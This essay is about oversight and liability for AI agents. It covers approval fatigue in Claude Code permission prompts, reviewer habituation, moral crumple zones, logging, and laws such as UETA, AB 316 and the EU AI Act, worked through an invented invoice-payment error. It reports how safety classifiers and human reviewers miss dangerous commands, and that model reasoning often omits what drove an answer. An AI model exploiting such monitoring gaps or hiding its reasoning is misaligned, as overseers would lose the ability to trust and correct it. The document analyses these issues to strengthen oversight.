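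The programming tool Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless, this rate alone proves little, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous one.

A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers programming tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that examines each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

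Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, so developers at work may well be more careful. But the planted commands were meant to be obvious, and a wrong ledger code is much harder to spot than a command that deletes files.

These figures can change the firm's decision. If the clerk caught 13.6 per cent of errors instead of 70, reviewing the 1,000 flagged invoices would leave about 276 errors, and only invoices with a chance of error above 7 per cent would be worth her time. If she caught only 5 per cent, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and the flagged invoices, with an error rate of 18 per cent, would no longer be worth the cost of review.

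People look more closely at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before a longer task, compared with 3 per cent of individual approval requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they spot dangers, since many probably want a different approach. A firm may get more from carefully reviewing new standing instructions than from approving thousands of actions separately.

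Anthropic's earlier data on agent autonomy show that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They appear to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision.

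Watching the agent and interrupting it may work for a programmer who has the session open, but nobody watches an invoice run as it happens, so the firm has to rely on the agent to stop and ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it.

### More output for the same reviewers

A reviewer who would check 50 cases a day thoroughly may only skim them if given 100. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect.

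The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The total more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
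| Pull requests with a human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for close review, and most of the extra work received a quick approval or none at all.

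The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that the measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet. The automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or the human comments may have prevented few defects.

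*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. There was almost no gap between changes by the same author in the same month, so part of the difference may come from who uses AI rather than from how reviewers treat its work.

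Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how 400 individual reviewers changed over time. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the earliest and latest tenth of these reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

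Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, since reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. The argument is not conclusive, because comments would also fall if the agents had improved and left reviewers less to comment on, and the study does not directly measure code quality.

### When a required reviewer protects a bad system

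The evidence that people miss errors has led some critics to reject human oversight as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee decisions made with algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the requirement then makes faulty systems seem acceptable. Officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system, and vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for harm the system causes.

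An accounts department could have the same problem. Suppose its auditors object that the agent books too many invoices wrongly. The firm adds an approval screen, and one clerk clicks through 450 invoices a day. The error rate barely changes, but the screen satisfies the auditors and lets the firm blame the clerk for the next wrong payment.

Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

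Defenders of human review can reply that much of the evidence concerns badly designed review. If a reviewer sees 50 requests in a row, with little information and strong reasons to hurry, her failures do not show how well she could do under better conditions, which the firm could provide.

The clerk needs the original invoice and the purchase order, with the disputed charge marked on both. An explanation from the agent is a poor substitute. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A sentence such as "this is a normal delivery charge" may only reassure her without helping her check the charge, as a marked line on the invoice would.

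She could also classify some charges before she sees the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* also summarises research on this kind of "cognitive forcing", which has found that people rely less on a recommendation if they decide first. Deciding first takes longer, so the firm might reserve it for large payments.

The firm can measure how many mistakes the clerk catches by planting errors in her queue. Suppose it adds 50 invoices with known errors over several months, and she catches 35 of them. Her catch rate is probably between 56 and 81 per cent, and the firm can use this estimate in the escalation rule. The planted errors also make her queue less monotonous. They have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the firm has to keep them out of the ledger.

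Finally, the reviewer needs enough time and the authority to reject invoices. Checking the 1,000 flagged invoices takes about an hour and a half a day, which one person can manage alongside other work. Rejecting an invoice should be as easy as accepting it, and her manager should not penalise her for holding up a payment. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

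Most of the evidence for these measures comes from separate, often short experiments, so a firm cannot assume that combining them will raise its clerk's catch rate to 70 per cent. But the reply is compatible with much of Green's argument. He asks for evidence that human oversight works before anyone depends on it, and a firm can get that evidence by planting errors. If the clerk finds only five of the 50 planted errors, the approval screen offers little protection and the firm should restrict the agent instead.

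### Keeping the reviewer's skills

A clerk can judge the agent's work because she has processed thousands of invoices herself. Her successor may never do so. If he sees only escalated cases, he learns how to settle disputes but not what an ordinary invoice from a given supplier looks like.

As the blog post on rubber stamps recounts, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983 that people who supervise a reliable machine lose practice in the work they must take over when it fails. He et al. cite recent research suggesting that long reliance on AI can also erode programmers' ability to check its output. These sources make the risk plausible, but they do not show how quickly an accounts clerk would lose her skills.

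The firm could have its clerks process 100 random invoices a month from start to finish without seeing the agent's answers. At five minutes each, this would take about eight hours. The firm would also learn how often the clerks make mistakes, which it needs to know to judge whether the agent is better or worse than they are.

### A second model as reviewer

Many companies now use one model to review another's work, because models don't tire as people do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 39 to 46 per cent of developers used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 per cent let AI comment on its own. The paper's interviews suggest that developers adopted AI reviewers because the number of pull requests was growing.

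Anthropic's experiment is encouraging for model reviewers, but it also gives reason for caution about combining checks. The published totals show how often the testers and the automatic check agreed on the 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 15 per cent of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Using both checks would have stopped only 943 commands instead of 937.

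Two language models' mistakes may overlap even more, particularly if the models have the same instructions. Suppose a second model catches 80 per cent of the firm's 300 errors when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, leaving 60. If half the errors instead come from both models misreading the ambiguous phrase "delivery charges" in the same way, the second model catches none of those 150 and 80 per cent of the rest, leaving 180.

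A model from another provider might avoid some of the agent's misreadings, but it may accept the material it receives too readily. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that audit code for security flaws rely too much on assurances from other software, as people do.

Before relying on such a check, the firm can measure the overlap by mixing 100 invoices that the agent got wrong with correct ones and counting how many of the errors the second model finds. If it finds 40 and each check costs 5 cents, the escalation rule gives a threshold of about 0.06 per cent, so the firm should have the model check almost every invoice. False alarms matter just as much. If the model objects to 5 per cent of the 9,700 correct invoices, a clerk has to look at 485 of them, which takes another 16 hours a month.

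## Who answers for what the agent does

One of the box supplier's invoices reaches the invented firm without an order number, and the covering email has none either. The agent searches for open orders by supplier name. The search tool returns a 4,100-euro order that the firm had placed with a printing company of a similar name. The invoice is for 4,180 euros, so the difference is within the 200 euros allowed for delivery charges, and the agent posts the invoice under the printer's name. A clerk approves the payment, the money goes to the printer's bank account, and the printer goes bankrupt a week later. (All figures about the firm are illustrative.)

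The firm still owes the box supplier 4,180 euros, because paying somebody else does not normally settle a debt. It can claim its money back from the bankrupt printer, but it will probably recover only a fraction. Somebody has to bear the loss, and somebody has to correct the process. There may also be somebody to blame, who is not necessarily the one who bears the loss.

### What each party controlled

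| Party | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the instructions | The rule "if the order number is missing, search by supplier name" | The supplier list contains two similar names |
| Process owner, here the head of accounts | The tests, the start date and the form of review | The test invoices all had order numbers |
| Reviewer, here the clerk | The choice to approve or reject | The name printed on the invoice, if she opened it |
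| Deployer, here the firm under its directors | Staffing, permissions and the choice of software | One clerk was approving 450 payments a day |
| Software vendor | The search tool, which returned only the closest match, and the approval screen | Other customers had reported similar mix-ups |
| Model developer | The model's training, including how readily it asks when information is missing | How often the model guesses in general, but nothing about this firm's suppliers |

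The clerk had the last chance to stop the payment, but she had only about a minute, and her screen showed a matching order. The head of accounts could have added invoices without order numbers to the tests. The vendor could have prevented the error for all its customers by making the search return both names. A firm with several hundred suppliers may have dozens of pairs of names this easy to confuse, so the risk from this pair is more obvious in hindsight than it was before the payment.

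The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. By that standard, the clerk is a poor choice. She would have to open 10,000 invoices a month to catch this error reliably, while the firm or its vendor could have a program compare the tax number on each invoice with the one in the supplier's record.

The firm usually can't make the employee pay for the loss. German courts, for example, normally release employees from liability to their employer for slight negligence and divide the loss between the two if the negligence was ordinary. The employee could still lose her job or her reputation.

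### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found faults throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been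 minor without human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored a recurring blockage and encouraged shortcuts in testing, and the regulators who tolerated such practices. The clerk's position is similar. If her screen shows "order found" and an amount, but not the supplier's name as printed on the invoice, she has to infer that the order belongs to the right supplier.

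A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish relies heavily on press coverage, which may differ from what courts decide. But the outcome of one case that was still open when she wrote fits her description. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

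When a process runs unattended, the person closest to the agent's actions may be whoever wrote its instructions rather than a reviewer. The employee who wrote "search by supplier name" two years ago may have had no part in choosing the search tool. Green's criticism suggests that adding an approval screen may only add another person to blame.

### One named owner for each agent

With six parties involved, each can blame another. A firm can avoid some of this blame-shifting by making one person responsible for the agent before it starts work. That person approves changes to the instructions, receives complaints and can stop the agent. When the box supplier phones about its unpaid invoice, the call reaches someone who has to find the cause.

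The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving every agent its own identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The supervising agent and the department are weak choices. Everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is watching the agent, and a supervising agent leaves open who is responsible unless a person answers for that agent too.

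The framework also describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC divides the work for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the system. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and watches for model changes, and specialists check each draft. However, this is PwC's own description, and an error in a draft report is much easier to correct than an error in a payment.

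The main danger of naming an owner is that she may be blamed for the agent's failures without having control over it. This happens if the head of accounts answers for the agent but cannot hire a second reviewer, refuse a software update or switch the agent off. If she asks for another reviewer and the directors refuse, the firm should record the refusal, and the directors become responsible for the lack of review time.

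### Records needed to reconstruct the payment

An investigator needs more than the payment order to find out what happened.

| Record | What it would show about this payment |
|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions, tool descriptions and model | Whether the rule about supplier names applied that day, and who had approved it |
| Inputs | The invoice and email as the model received them, with any retrieved passages |
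| Tool calls and their results | That the search returned one order although two suppliers had similar names |
| Permissions | Which payments the agent could request, and on whose authority |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, after how long, and what the screen displayed |
| Changes to supplier data | Whether anyone had altered a name or an account number |

The tool results matter most here because they would show the firm that the search had dropped the right supplier, so the model could not have chosen it. Without them, the firm would see only a payment to the wrong company and would probably blame the model.

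An approval record with only a user name and a time would suggest that the clerk had checked everything. A saved copy of the screen would show that the supplier's printed name did not appear there.

IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the logs of failed runs. It also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user, along with any authority the user delegated. As a rule of thumb, users should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a clerk may approve payments up to 5,000 euros, an agent acting for her should not be able to approve 20,000.

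In one of the framework's examples, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll and records both the agent's authority and its actions. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Special hardware blocks any action outside these limits, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed records every step, including the blocked ones. An investigator could therefore find out who authorised the maximum and what the agent tried to do. The description comes from the company and includes no independent test.

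The firm also has to decide how long to keep these records. A supplier may complain after a year, and nobody can tell in advance which detail will matter. But invoices and emails contain personal data, which European law does not allow a firm to keep longer than it needs. A reasonable compromise may be to keep the tool calls and version numbers for several years and full copies of correspondence for less time.

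### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

Suppose the head of accounts asks the agent why it chose the printer, and it replies that the order number matched, although the invoice had no order number. The model generates this answer after the event, from the question and whatever log it receives, as with the Replit agent's messages about having "panicked".

The reasoning that many models write before they act is better evidence, because it comes from the run itself and can influence the action. It can still omit the factor that determined the action. IMDA warns that such reasoning "may not be a faithful explanation of the agent's actions" and cites Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent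 of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but an investigator cannot assume that they disclose everything.

A controlled rerun is more informative. The firm switches off the payment tools and gives the same model version the same invoice 20 times, then another 20 times with a corrected search that returns both suppliers. If the agent chooses the printer 19 times in the first set and once in the second, the faulty search very probably caused the error, whatever explanation the agent gave. If it chooses the printer 15 times in each set, the firm should look at the instructions or the model instead.

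The firm can run this test only if it kept the original run's inputs and the provider still offers the model. The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead, for example when it mentions a document the investigator overlooked.

### Contracts that software makes

The firm's legal duty to the box supplier is much the same as if a clerk had made the payment. An order the agent should never have placed is a harder case. In the earlier example, the firm's purchasing agent ordered 4,000 boxes instead of 400, and the supplier had already cut the cardboard.

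In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Minnesota's version includes the section *325L.14 Automated Transactions*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond independently, without a person's review. That definition covers a simple ordering script and, on its plain wording, an agent built on a language model.

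Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to the person whose act it was, and the comment includes the acts of a person's electronic agent among their own. One of its examples is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when it receives certain stock data. The firm therefore could not escape the order for 4,000 boxes just by proving that nobody had seen it.

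Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and have gained no benefit from them. This protects a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website, but not a firm whose own agent made the error.

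The firm might be able to cancel the order if it had agreed on an error check with the supplier, such as a second confirmation of unusually large orders. It could cancel if it did its part of the check, the supplier did not, and the check would have revealed the error. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the firm's chances would depend partly on whether the supplier had reason to know the order was wrong. A supplier that has delivered 400 boxes every month for five years might well have had reason to.

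*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a judgment of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how hard it is to apply that law to software. After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, programs exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were based on a mistake. The court reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, it had to consider what the programmer knew or believed from the writing of the program to the trade. The programmer had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and Quoine lost.

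With a language model, there may be no programmer who decided what the software would do at such a price. A court could instead consider what the person who wrote the standing instructions knew, or what the company as a whole knew, but *Quoine* does not settle whose knowledge counts.

The comment to the American Act anticipates part of this problem. It justifies the user's responsibility by calling the electronic agent a tool without volition of its own, which works only within its preset programming. It adds that future software might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly. This passage seems to give a party only a weak argument for escaping a contract on the ground that the Act does not fit modern agents. The definition requires only that the software act without review, and a firm that chose to let it do so is a natural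 party to hold to the result.

### A chatbot's statement and an agent's action

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied, and received no refund.

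To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that he had shown all five. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

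Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. The quoted phrase is the tribunal's summary, though press reports often attribute it to the airline.

The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. As Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no reason why it should not answer for the chatbot, and it relied on contract terms without producing them.

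The case also concerned information rather than an action. Moffatt lost money because he believed a statement and then bought the tickets himself. The case would be a close parallel if the firm's agent wrongly told the box supplier that payment was on its way, and the supplier spent money because of that. It is less useful for an agent that has itself issued a refund or sent a payment, because the dispute may then be about whether the company can get its money back, which the tribunal did not have to consider.

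### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has gone further with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The prohibition took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted.

The law does not make defendants liable for everything their AI does. They may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. If the box supplier sued in California over the misdirected payment, the firm could not use the agent's independent choice as a defense, but it could present evidence about the vendor's search tool. That evidence would probably not help against a simple claim for an unpaid invoice, because the firm would owe the money no matter who was at fault.

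When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. The bill may therefore have changed little in practice. Its supporters wanted to rule the argument out before years of litigation. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The enacted text explicitly permits evidence on these three subjects.

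That compromise leaves courts with a difficult distinction to draw. A vendor can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments may sound much alike when nobody can fully predict the system's behaviour. A court could separate them by asking whether the general kind of error was foreseeable. For example, confusing two similar names is a familiar mistake, even if nobody could have predicted it for this particular invoice.

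### European law on high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to uses it lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Ordinary invoice handling is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to the firm's payment agent.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements address several weaknesses of the clerk's position, but a firm could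 formally meet them without measuring how many errors its reviewer catches.

A firm can move its agent into the EU AI Act's high-risk category by giving it new instructions. If the firm told its invoice agent to also rank job applicants, Article 25 could make the firm the system's provider, with the duties of a developer, because it had changed the system's purpose.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

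Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

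The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm each result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so a human signature at the bank does not take the score outside Article 22.

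The box supplier is a company, so Article 22 does not protect it. But the same software could easily fall under Article 22 in the personnel department, for example if an agent ranks 200 applicants and a manager rejects everyone below tenth place without reading the applications.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone might have a claim if a defective agent deletes their family photographs. The firm has no such claim, because it is not an individual and its loss of 4,180 euros is purely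 financial.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has chosen to issue guidance specifically for agents. The government launched IMDA's framework in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. An update on 20 May added case studies and new practices for multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

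Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it both remain accountable for its actions. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves open how they divide responsibility, and a firm could use it to blame the clerk who oversees the agent. The framework partly guards against this by asking organisations to check whether human approval works. They can track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may suggest that reviewers approve actions without reading them, but do not prove it.

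The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. For the invented firm, reviewing only selected payments makes more sense than reviewing all of them, and the framework suggests requiring approval for payments that are unusual or above a certain amount. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not go ahead. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests asking the reviewer for a written reason before they approve or reject. Asking for a reason either way keeps rejecting as easy as approving.

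Since the framework is guidance, ignoring it does not in itself make a company liable. A court might still consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

### What vendor contracts leave to the firm

The firm's best chance of recovering part of its loss is usually its contract with the software vendor. Such contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profit. They often promise only that the software will work largely as described, and make the customer responsible for checking its output.

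If the firm pays the vendor 1,500 euros a month, the limit would be 18,000 euros. The single payment of 4,180 euros is below that, but the firm would still have to prove a breach of contract. Ten such payments would total 41,800 euros, and the firm would bear at least 23,800 euros of that even if the vendor admitted fault. The firm may have no contract with the model developer, because the vendor buys access to the model. The vendor's claim against the developer probably has a similar limit.

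Vendors have a reasonable argument for such limits. A company that charges 1,500 euros a month cannot insure payments worth millions. The customer also decides which payments the agent makes and can cap them. The counter-argument is that a vendor with little to lose has less reason to fix a search tool that misleads hundreds of customers, each of which sees only the rare mistake that affects it.

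Before signing, the firm can negotiate a higher limit for particular faults, advance notice of model changes and access to the logs. IMDA recommends settling security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and asking for features such as logs of tool calls. If the vendor refuses, the firm can restrict what the agent does, for example by letting it post invoices but having the firm's own software select the payments.

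### Does existing law leave a gap?

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that the box supplier gets paid in any case, because the firm made the contract, chose to use an agent and cannot pass the debt on to software. *Moffatt*, the electronic-transactions laws and AB 316 lead to the same result in different ways, and none treats the agent as a person. On this view, a special liability law would mainly add uncertainty.

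The case for a liability gap is stronger where the victim has no contract with the firm. Suppose the agent wrongly reports a small supplier's customer to a credit agency, and the customer loses a loan. Under negligence law, the firm is liable only if it was careless. If it had tested the agent, limited its permissions and checked samples of its work, a court might find that the firm was not careless, and the customer would bear the loss.

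If a clerk had carelessly made the same mistake, the employer would usually be liable even if it had chosen and supervised her well. This rule, called vicarious liability, requires that a person was at fault. Treating the agent as a tool can therefore leave a victim worse off than if an employee had done the work. One remedy would be to hold the firm liable when the agent's conduct falls short of a careful employee's. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) similarly argues for objective standards of behaviour, because software has no intentions for a court to examine.

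Opponents can reply that courts may reach a similar result without new rules by demanding more care from firms that let software act unsupervised. That is possible, but a victim would have to sue to find out, and would need evidence when the firm holds the logs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

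In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California decided in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the vendor of screening software, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a vendor cannot always leave responsibility for its product to its customers.

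In March 2026, another judge of the same court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and the judge thought Amazon was likely to win on that point. Perplexity appealed. The case concerns an agent's actions rather than a chatbot's words, and the court directed its order at the company behind the agent. But the dispute is about access to a website, so it does not determine who pays when an agent with every permission it needs sends 4,180 euros to the wrong company.
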